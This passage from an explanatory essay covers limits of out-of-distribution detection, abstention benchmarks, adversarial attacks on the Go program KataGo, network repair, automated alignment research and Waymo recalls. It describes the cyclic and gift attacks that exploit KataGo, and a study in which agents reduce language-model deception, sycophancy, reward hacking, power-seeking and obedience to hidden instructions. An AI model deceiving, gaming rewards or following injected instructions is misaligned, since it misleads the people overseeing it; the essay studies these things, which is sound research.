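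The Mahalanobis score also fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that didn't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images but still contributed to the distance. When the researchers kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

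Scores based on logits fail in different ways. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so a network can reasonably give the label low confidence even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks can also give confident labels to unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. On a collection of striped textures, all the logit-based scores performed at about chance level.

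The miss rates below come from their tests of networks trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. ResNet-50 is the standard classifier from the experiments on underspecification, and DINOv2 is a much larger network first trained on internet-scale data. The "largest logit" score is the highest logit, without softmax applied.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, MSP | ResNet-50, largest logit | DINOv2, MSP | DINOv2, largest logit |
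|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the 1,000 labels | 77% | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| Textures | 66% | 54% | 48% | 34% |
| iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) | 70% | 70% | 45% | 38% |

The average miss rate for MSP over 14 networks was 66.5%. Results on text were similar. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, got 96.3% of familiar pairs right. On pairs based on image captions, the miss rate was at least 95% for every score the researchers tried, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

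### Larger networks, ensembles and practice outliers

The table shows that scale helps, and Li and colleagues found the same tendency across 54 networks. Up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, detection improved almost linearly with a network's accuracy. Above that level, the results depended more on the data used for initial training. Some of the best networks had trained on the larger collection that the "unfamiliar" objects came from, so the objects were not really unfamiliar to them. The same problem complicated the tests of CLIP. For the largest network, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the detectors in actual use did considerably worse.

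Another remedy is to train several copies of a network and flag an input when they disagree. The underspecification experiments offer some support for this, since copies of ResNet-50 disagreed more often about objects in unusual positions than about ordinary images. Li and colleagues object that disagreement between copies reflects uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They tested this by fitting a range of plausible weights for the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

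Their objection assumes that enough familiar data determines the weights. That was not true of the toy classifier in the previous section, so copies of it could keep disagreeing about cartoon cats however much familiar data they were trained on. Ensembles may therefore be more useful than an experiment on one layer suggests. But they still measure disagreement about labels, so if every copy has learned that fur means "cat", they will all label the dog a cat and the ensemble will not flag it as unfamiliar.

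Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure. Alongside the labelled pictures, engineers show it a collection of unrelated ones and penalise any departure from equal probabilities:

loss = (average error on labelled pictures) + α × (average departure from equal probabilities on outliers)

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues applied this method to a network trained on ten kinds of object. It improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar objects but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Teaching the network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures also lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on pictures that showed the ten familiar kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, in a changed style or quality.

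Engineers can also add an "other" label for unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It labelled bottles and cans "other", since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The label works when its examples represent what will turn up later. Li and colleagues say this isn't possible in automated driving, because the surprises differ each time.

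### What theory rules out

Better methods may close some of these gaps, but some limits apply to every method. Fang and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, asked when detection is learnable. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar source of inputs, where the learner receives examples only from the familiar source. Detection is learnable if a single method approaches the best achievable performance in every situation as it receives more examples.

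The test-set bound for ordinary classification needed no assumption about the source. Fang and colleagues prove that detection has no equally general guarantee. The problem arises when the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap, so that the same picture could have come from either. Whether to flag such a picture depends on how often each source produces it, but the training examples provide no information about the unfamiliar source.

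Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the learner can collect any number of examples. Suppose every input is a point between 0 and 1 and training has supplied ten of them. The familiar inputs might come from the whole line, or only from a tiny stretch around each of the ten points, with unfamiliar inputs filling the gaps. The training examples would be the same in both cases, so whether a detector accepts or flags points in the gaps, it will be wrong in one of them. More examples make the gaps smaller, but a finer pattern of gaps will always fit the examples equally well.

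Fang and colleagues also give a more hopeful result for fully connected networks, a basic design. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, these networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition because each pixel takes one of a limited number of values. But there are so many possible pictures that a guarantee about what happens with enough examples is of little practical use.

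Distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps more. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from everything the familiar source can produce. The detector accepts an input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none is that close, and it flags fewer familiar inputs as the examples fill in the region those inputs come from. If that region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number can grow exponentially with the number of measurements per input, which makes the guarantee hard to use on raw pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the separation may exist among a network's features instead, but it did not exist there for the dogs and cats.

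Any detector that reduces an input to a single score must also miss some changes in the source of its inputs. Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier proof of this. Suppose that some of the photographs that score exactly 0.98 were taken indoors and others outdoors. A new source could produce more of the outdoor ones and fewer of the indoor ones while keeping the total at 0.98 the same. If the total at every other score also stays the same, the distribution of scores doesn't change, so a detector that uses only the score flags inputs as often as before. Jaziri and colleagues construct several different sources this way, and no threshold on the score can tell them apart.

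The proof does not show that a detector must miss an aeroplane, because the sources it constructs produce the same photographs as the original in different proportions. It is about detecting a change in the mixture. Jaziri and colleagues' experiments revealed a more practical problem. Several detectors built on networks trained on ten kinds of object separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with a high AUROC, but their scores gave little indication of why a picture was unfamiliar. Adversarial and flipped pictures scored closest to the familiar ones, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as stranger. This matters because a system should respond differently to a dirty lens and to an object it has no label for. Jaziri and colleagues therefore propose recording many measurements as a generative model removes noise from a picture. In their tests, this method detected unfamiliar inputs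 at least as well as leading methods and also identified the type of shift.

### Why likely does not mean familiar

Generative models learn the distribution of the training inputs, p(x), rather than their labels, so they can estimate how likely the source was to produce a given image. Researchers have repeatedly found that these estimates are higher for some unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, even though this approach seems to be a more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

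Part of the explanation is that likelihood here means probability density, which can be high in a region so small that few inputs fall in it. Suppose, for example, that a picture consists of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The picture's density is proportional to exp(−½S), where S is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Nearly every picture drawn this way has an S of about 1,000. A uniform grey picture, with every number equal to 0, has an S of 0, so its density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of an ordinary picture. A perfect model of the source would therefore give the grey picture the highest likelihood, even though the source would almost never produce it.

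Flagging pictures whose S is far from 1,000 would catch the grey one, but Li and colleagues object that somebody has to choose to check S. Someone could instead check whether the average of the 1,000 numbers is close to 0, as it should be, and the grey picture would pass.

Their other objection is that a good detector must also take the unfamiliar source into account. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a generative model supplies only the denominator. They illustrate this with familiar numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates numbers closer to 0 as likelier, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates smaller numbers as likelier and reaches 0.92, because the unfamiliar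 numbers happen to be larger on average.

Experiments on images support this. Li and colleagues trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect pictures of objects. Beyond a certain point, models that fitted the faces better were worse at detecting the objects. A newer image generator trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions even though it had never trained on them.

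### When detection works

These results do not rule out useful detectors, particularly where the unfamiliar inputs are very different from the familiar ones or where engineers know what could go wrong. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training images. As an example of the second case, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors on programs that had learned by trial and error to control simulated robots, land a spacecraft and play a simple video game. Partway through each run, the researchers introduced a fault, such as a corrupted sensor reading or an action carried out incorrectly.

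Their best detector learned from fault-free runs to predict how the machine's state changes after each action. It flagged a fault when its prediction error, averaged over 20 steps, was too high. Its AUROC was 0.958, and at a setting that caught 95% of the faulty steps, it raised false alarms on 12.8% of the normal ones. It could detect a broken motor without having trained on the faults because a broken motor changes the relation between action and movement, which the detector measured. A fault that left that relation intact would need a different detector.

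Some detectors appear to work only because of how researchers test them. In an earlier study on the same benchmark, one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when its scores after a fault were compared with its scores earlier in the same run, but only 0.54 when they were compared with scores from a fault-free run at the same moment. Prediction errors often rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. In the newer study, eight of the 15 detectors flagged faults in normal runs when later scores were compared with earlier ones from the same run.

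Another reply to the critics is that a detector only needs to find the unfamiliar inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 cartoons and labels 950 of them correctly. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 and discard 950 correct answers to avoid 50 mistakes. Likewise, failing to flag the caption-based sentences does no harm where BART still labels them correctly. Li and colleagues largely accept this for covariate shift. They point out that engineers deliberately design networks whose output stays the same when, for example, an object moves within the picture, so it makes little sense to expect the output to signal such changes.

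Under semantic shift, the goals of detecting unfamiliar inputs and catching errors coincide. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog, so any answer it gives is wrong and the detector has to catch it. The AUROC of 0.537 is therefore just as serious when the aim is to catch errors.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared scores for deciding which inputs a system should decline, judging them by how many errors remained as the system declined more inputs. For catching mistakes on familiar kinds of image, simple scores based on the output probabilities did best. This makes sense because those scores measure uncertainty between labels. On unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network's design and on how different the images were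 from the training data. In convolutional networks, an older design, scores based on the margin between labels did best on images close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less like it. In vision transformers, a newer design, different scores did best.

An engineer who doesn't know what inputs will turn up therefore can't just pick the top-ranked detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly solve this by predicting a shortlist of suitable detectors from how tightly the network's features cluster around each label. They fitted the prediction on one network design and applied it to another without using any unfamiliar images for the second design. The best detector on the shortlist had an average shortfall from the best available that was 55 to 80% smaller than that of any single fixed detector, but an engineer still has to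 choose from the shortlist.

### Language models that should decline to answer

A language model can write "I don't know", so researchers don't need to choose a score or a threshold to test whether it abstains. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs such a test with a set of difficult factual questions, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool and is instructed that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, so it should answer only if confident.

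Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in a particular unit, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right, so it is better thought of as a guessing rate. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured rates between 4% and 59% for leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate, at its maximum effort setting, and two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at a medium setting), had the lowest.

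The guessing rate of 59% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy in the test. Its net score, the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of all the questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. A model with much less knowledge could have a far lower guessing rate and still give more wrong answers, because it would have many more questions on which to guess. The number of wrong answers matters to someone who reads every answer, while the guessing rate matters to someone who wants to know whether the model can detect gaps in its knowledge.

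Even for that purpose, a low rate can mislead. A model that answers all of 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, has a guessing rate of 100% because it never abstains. If it instead declines half the questions at random, it gets 30 right, 20 wrong and abstains on 50. Its guessing rate falls to 20/70, or 29%, although it is no better at identifying the questions it would get wrong. Its net score, by contrast, gets worse, falling from 20 to 10. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, it would also have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

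Those earlier results show that a more accurate model can be much worse at abstaining. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the two most accurate models, with 39% of its answers correct, but its guessing rate was 81%. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its guessing rate was 26%. Over the whole test, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions and Haiku to about 22%.

Jackson and colleagues, citing earlier research, blame benchmarks that reward correct answers but don't penalize wrong ones, which makes guessing the best strategy. If that is right, developers should be able to reduce guessing by rewarding something else. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. This means the model changed more in when it answered than in what it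 could recall. Its successor's rate was 59% in November, which suggests that such gains may not last, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the firm had since removed questions that had become too easy.

These questions are a narrower test than the aeroplane. A clearly worded question about contract law is a familiar kind of input for a language model, which may lack only the particular fact. A low guessing rate is evidence that a model can recognise such gaps when instructed to look for them. It is weaker evidence that the model can recognise a kind of input that was absent from its training text.

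## Does retraining on known failures repair unknown ones?

An input that a detector flags, or that a network gets wrong in use, can become a training example. Robotaxi companies, for example, recall cars to update their software after failures on the road. Retraining usually fixes most of the known failures. People disagree about how many undiscovered failures it also fixes.

### The repair loop and its best case

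To repair a network, engineers collect inputs on which it failed, label them correctly, retrain it on the old and new examples together, and check that it still handles the inputs it handled before. Then they put it into use and repeat the process when more failures occur or when they find some by searching. Researchers call this adversarial training when they find the failures by attacking the network.

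In the best case, each fix covers a whole class of situations. The toy classifier from the section on scale needed only one labelled cartoon to recognise every cartoon with a cat's outline. If common classes of failure also turn up first, the failure rate falls quickly. Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs, and the most common class accounts for half of those failures, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on. After five fixes it fails on about 0.03% of inputs, and after ten on about 0.001%. For some simplified learning problems, the total number of mistakes has a provable limit.

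If the same 1% instead consists of a million equally rare classes, fixing five of them, or even five hundred, makes no measurable difference. Retraining can also make the network less reliable if a fix breaks something that used to work.

The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, might have either one or two bugs that retraining could fix or so many flaws that a new attacker could always find another. Researchers have since tested this more thoroughly in Go than anyone has in most practical applications.

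### Attack and repair in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to examine possible continuations before each move. KataGo plays better the more positions it examines.

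In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while doing so could still change the result. The next attacker they trained never won by the passing trick, but it found another weakness.

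In this attack, called the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it while KataGo does not respond to the threat. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 72% when it examined ten million. Both settings make KataGo far stronger than any human player, yet the attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several top programs.

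KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by retraining the program. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from ring positions that people had set up by hand. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program. It never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained that attacker further against it, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The attacker still captured rings, using an only slightly different method.

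They also trained an attacker from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, and it learned what they call the gift attack. The attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo gives away two of its own, as if it could recapture. But Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so KataGo can't recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo searching 512 positions per move, and training it took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

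In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which beat the version released that May. They also alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender could usually beat the attacker it trained against and all the earlier ones. After the ninth round, they trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the earlier rounds, using less than 5% of the defended program's total computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.

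| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
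| Program after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

KataGo trained on ring positions from May 2023 to May 2024, yet the cyclic attackers' win rate at 4,096 positions rose from 47% to 75%. The attackers were trained differently, so the increase does not prove that KataGo's defence got weaker, but it shows that a year of fixes was far from eliminating the failures.

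Tseng and colleagues concede that all their defences increased the computing power needed for an attack. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the nine-round program searched more deeply, and a second new attacker also did badly at that search depth. The figure of 5% also makes the attack look less demanding than it was, because the defended program's total includes all the computing power used to teach KataGo to play Go in the first place. The nine rounds themselves took about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and the new attacker took about 1,400, or a fifth as much. In those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as retraining the defender. Since defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if researchers could generate a large and varied collection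 of attacks with much less computation than they need now.

### A different design

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it searches deeply. A retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move. Self-play training therefore remains a likely cause of the weakness, though a deeper transformer might behave differently.

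Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the earlier cyclic attack, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70.4% for a purely convolutional network and 23.9% for the mixed one. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and newly trained attackers had defeated the other defences. By September 2026, KataGo's official training had also moved to transformer models, but the 2024 results give little reason to assume that this change alone removes the weakness.

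### Whose classes of failure?

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the Go experiments, Wu explained why the fixes covered so little. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, the empty space inside it, the safety of the group it encloses, and the order in which the players can capture each other's groups, among other things. Even eight yes-or-no features would give 256 combinations. Ordinary groups also vary enormously, but self-play produces many of them and few rings. In Wu's view, an attacker converges more or less arbitrarily on one or two of the resulting flaws and doesn't search for the others, so a fix based on that attacker leaves most of the flaws in place.

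A person would see the same mistake in all these positions. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur can defend against every cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. But the retrained networks' defenses did not transfer smoothly from one kind of ring to the next. A fix covers the inputs that the network processes in similar ways, and engineers can't tell which inputs those are from their own description of the problem. CLIP's failure on doodles had a similar cause.

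The gift attack has a related explanation. According to Wu, the shape in which KataGo gives away two stones also occurs in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the rule against repeating a position doesn't apply. When Wu changed that rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions did not change, even though the rule decides who wins. A network that ignores the rule is right almost every time, so ordinary training provides very few examples that would correct it.

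### Do attacks predict natural surprises?

One could object that nobody needs a Go program to withstand an opponent who spends months of computing time looking for its flaws. Most unfamiliar inputs come from the weather, new products or unusual patients, not from anyone trying to make the network fail. Tseng and colleagues allow for this difference by defining human robustness relative to an environment. A system is human-robust in an environment if letting a competent person take over some decisions, at any point, would not reliably have produced a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard when the environment included attackers that people could train at reasonable cost. The same programs might meet it against ordinary opponents, because those opponents rarely build rings.

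The weakness existed before the attack because self-play rarely produced rings, and anything else that produced them could expose it. After the attack became known, people playing Go online found more ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added these to the training as well. An attack can therefore reveal a gap in the training data much sooner than ordinary use would, but its win rate does not measure how often that gap would come up in ordinary use.

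The win rates are also weak evidence of how well a repair works on inputs nobody selected. Suppose retraining cuts the share of ring positions that a program misjudges from 90% to 1%. The program would then rarely fail against players who form rings by accident, but an attacker who can steer every game into the remaining 1% would still win nearly every time. The win rates in Go would look much the same if retraining had fixed only a few positions. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test the program on a random sample of ring positions, including kinds it had not trained on.

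### Repair with a guarantee

Sotoudeh and Thakur made such measurements for three networks in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), using a method guaranteed to fix the failures in the collection. In an earlier paper, *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019), they patched a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions and found that patching one region of inputs sometimes improved others.

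Repair is difficult because changing one weight has two effects. In the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur studied, each unit is either on and passes a signal forward, or off and outputs zero. A new weight changes the strength of the signals and may also switch units on or off, which makes the output change in irregular ways that are hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore use two copies of the network, a fixed one that determines which units are on and a second one that computes the output. The repair changes only the second copy's weights. For any given input, the output then changes in direct proportion to changes in the weights of a single layer.

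Their example is a small network that returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first requirement means a must be between 0.6 and 1. With a = 0.6, the second output is −1.9 + 1.5b + c, so 1.5b + c must be at least 1.7. The smallest total change that achieves this is b = 1.13 and c = 0. Standard linear programming software solves such problems with very many weights. It either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that repairs every case or proves that no change to that layer can.

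The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. For example, a line of pictures with every intermediate amount of fog connects a clear picture of a handwritten digit to a foggy version of it. The network's output along that line is made up of straight segments, so if the repaired network gives the right label at both ends of each segment, it also gives the right label everywhere in between.

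The researchers compared this method with fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on a small set of new examples. They repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs that such networks commonly get wrong, a digit classifier on 100 lines of foggy pictures, and the collision-avoidance network on ten sets of situations in which it gave unsafe advice. Each range in the table covers two settings of a method.

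| Result after repair | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: accuracy lost on ordinary photographs | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
| Digits: accuracy on other foggy digits (19.5% before) | 62.4 to 65.5% | 57.2 to 79.5% |
| Digits: accuracy lost on clear digits | 2.4 to 5.9 points | 3.2 to 31.4 points |
| Aircraft: other failures still not fixed, out of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
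| Aircraft: correct cases that the repair broke, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |

The repairs extended to similar inputs. Provable repair corrected the collision-avoidance network's advice in 5,176 of the 5,466 failures outside the repair set. But it guarantees correct results only on the repair set, and it left a third or more of the foggy digits misclassified. Fine-tuning offers no guarantee, but its better setting fixed considerably more of the foggy digits than provable repair did.

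Sotoudeh and Thakur could not measure the effect on inputs similar to the photographs. The foggy digits all have fog in common, but the photographs share no feature that would determine which other pictures count as similar. Unexpected failures in ordinary use may often lack a common feature too. An engineer who has fixed 752 unrelated mistakes doesn't know whether they belong to one class of situations, or what that class is.

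Later methods extend the guarantee to more complicated inputs. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier methods must check every corner of the region under repair, and a region in which 784 pixels can each vary independently has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The paper's method, PatchPro, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small extra network, or patch, for the neighbourhood of each known failure, meaning all the pictures that differ from it by at most a fixed amount per pixel. Training continues until a verification program confirms that the patched network gives the right label throughout the neighbourhood. For inputs outside all of these neighbourhoods, PatchPro chooses patches by a rule of thumb, which may help but is not covered by the proof.

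### Updates that break what used to work

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a network got right and the new version gets wrong. Fine-tuning the collision-avoidance network caused 650 negative flips. These matter more in practice than in the table, because the table's two test sets were the same size, one with only failures and the other with only successes, whereas a network in use mostly succeeds. If the network got 9,900 of every 10,000 inputs right, fine-tuning at the table's rates would fix 96 of the 100 failures and break about 1,180 of the successes.

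Engineers can avoid much of this damage. A gentler form of fine-tuning that changed only one layer broke fewer than 1% of the correct cases, and for two of the layers it also fixed all 5,466 of the other failures. But the resulting networks got between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, up from 3 for the original network. On the photographs, gentle fine-tuning didn't reduce ordinary accuracy but fixed almost nothing. Engineers who still have the original training data can include it when they retrain, which helps the network keep its old answers. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that such data is often private or lost, and that full retraining can also introduce new errors.

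Negative flips can occur even when the new examples do no harm. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate but often disagreed, even about ordinary images. When two copies disagree about an image, at most one is right, so replacing one copy with the other would correct some errors and introduce others, while overall accuracy would barely change. A rise in accuracy of one percentage point could mean that an update corrected the model's output on 1% of inputs and introduced no errors, or that it corrected 6% and introduced errors on 5%, so engineers have to compare the two versions input by input to find negative flips.

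The Go program that went through nine rounds of repair had a similar problem. Its practice games against strange opponents had made it better at defending against them but worse at ordinary Go. When both programs examined 4,096 positions per move, it lost 66% of its games against the undefended version of KataGo it started from.

### What "well-characterized" limits

The repair loop has recently become much faster because AI agents can run it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models (roughly two to seven billion weights each). The ten were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, violating privacy, seeking power, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed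 measure of success), obeying instructions hidden in data, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

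share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method had to improve every benchmark to succeed. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For the seven failures on which human researchers also proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, but the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

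For each failure, the top method was also tested on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and it did better than the original model in all ten cases. It also did better in almost all of the tests with Petri, an automated tool that holds conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. When the agents worked on just one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Variety in the training data similarly helped CLIP with sketches. The study is also the best evidence so far that a repair can cover a class of situations as people define it, if the known failures are varied enough.

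Petri probes a model in many ways, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the hardest test from Go, in which researchers trained an attacker against each repaired system until it found an attack that worked. The defended Go programs also did well until researchers ran that test.

"Well-characterized" in the title means that somebody had already named and defined each failure and built several ways to measure it. The unseen benchmark for deception still measured deception, so it tested whether a repair works on new examples of a known problem. It could not reveal a problem for which nobody had written a benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that agents then have nothing to improve. An earlier or parallel version on Anthropic's research blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*,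 but the experiments support the narrower one.

The check for regressions has the same limit. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed. Repairing one failure can also make another worse. When the team had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it worked on all ten failures together, and the team rejected any change that made one of them significantly worse. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

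The choice of measure also matters more when repair is faster. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which agents did similar research, and reports that the scores they were raising often failed to capture the purpose of the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. People who can judge a model only by the available benchmarks may think it is repaired once it has improved on all of them.

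Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast failures. It would learn from earlier generations of AI systems, using what people knew about each generation to predict the failures that appeared in the next. Engineers could then build benchmarks for the most likely failures in advance. This might help them repair some failures they would not otherwise have foreseen, but the forecaster would have learned from past failures, so it would have the least evidence for predicting failures without precedent.

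## Did software updates fix the failures of robotaxis on the road?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been finding and fixing failures in cars that already drive on public roads. When its cars prove to have a safety defect, the company files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall is usually a software update that reaches the whole fleet within about two weeks. The company filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

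| Failure | Recall filed | Cars | State of the fix at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Complete since 17 November |
| Driving into floodwater | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Update under way, complete on 29 June |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | None, cars kept off freeways |
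| Mishandling police hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Complete since 6 November |

The school bus fix and the June freeway fix have been in use long enough to judge by their results on the road, and incidents continued after both.

### School buses

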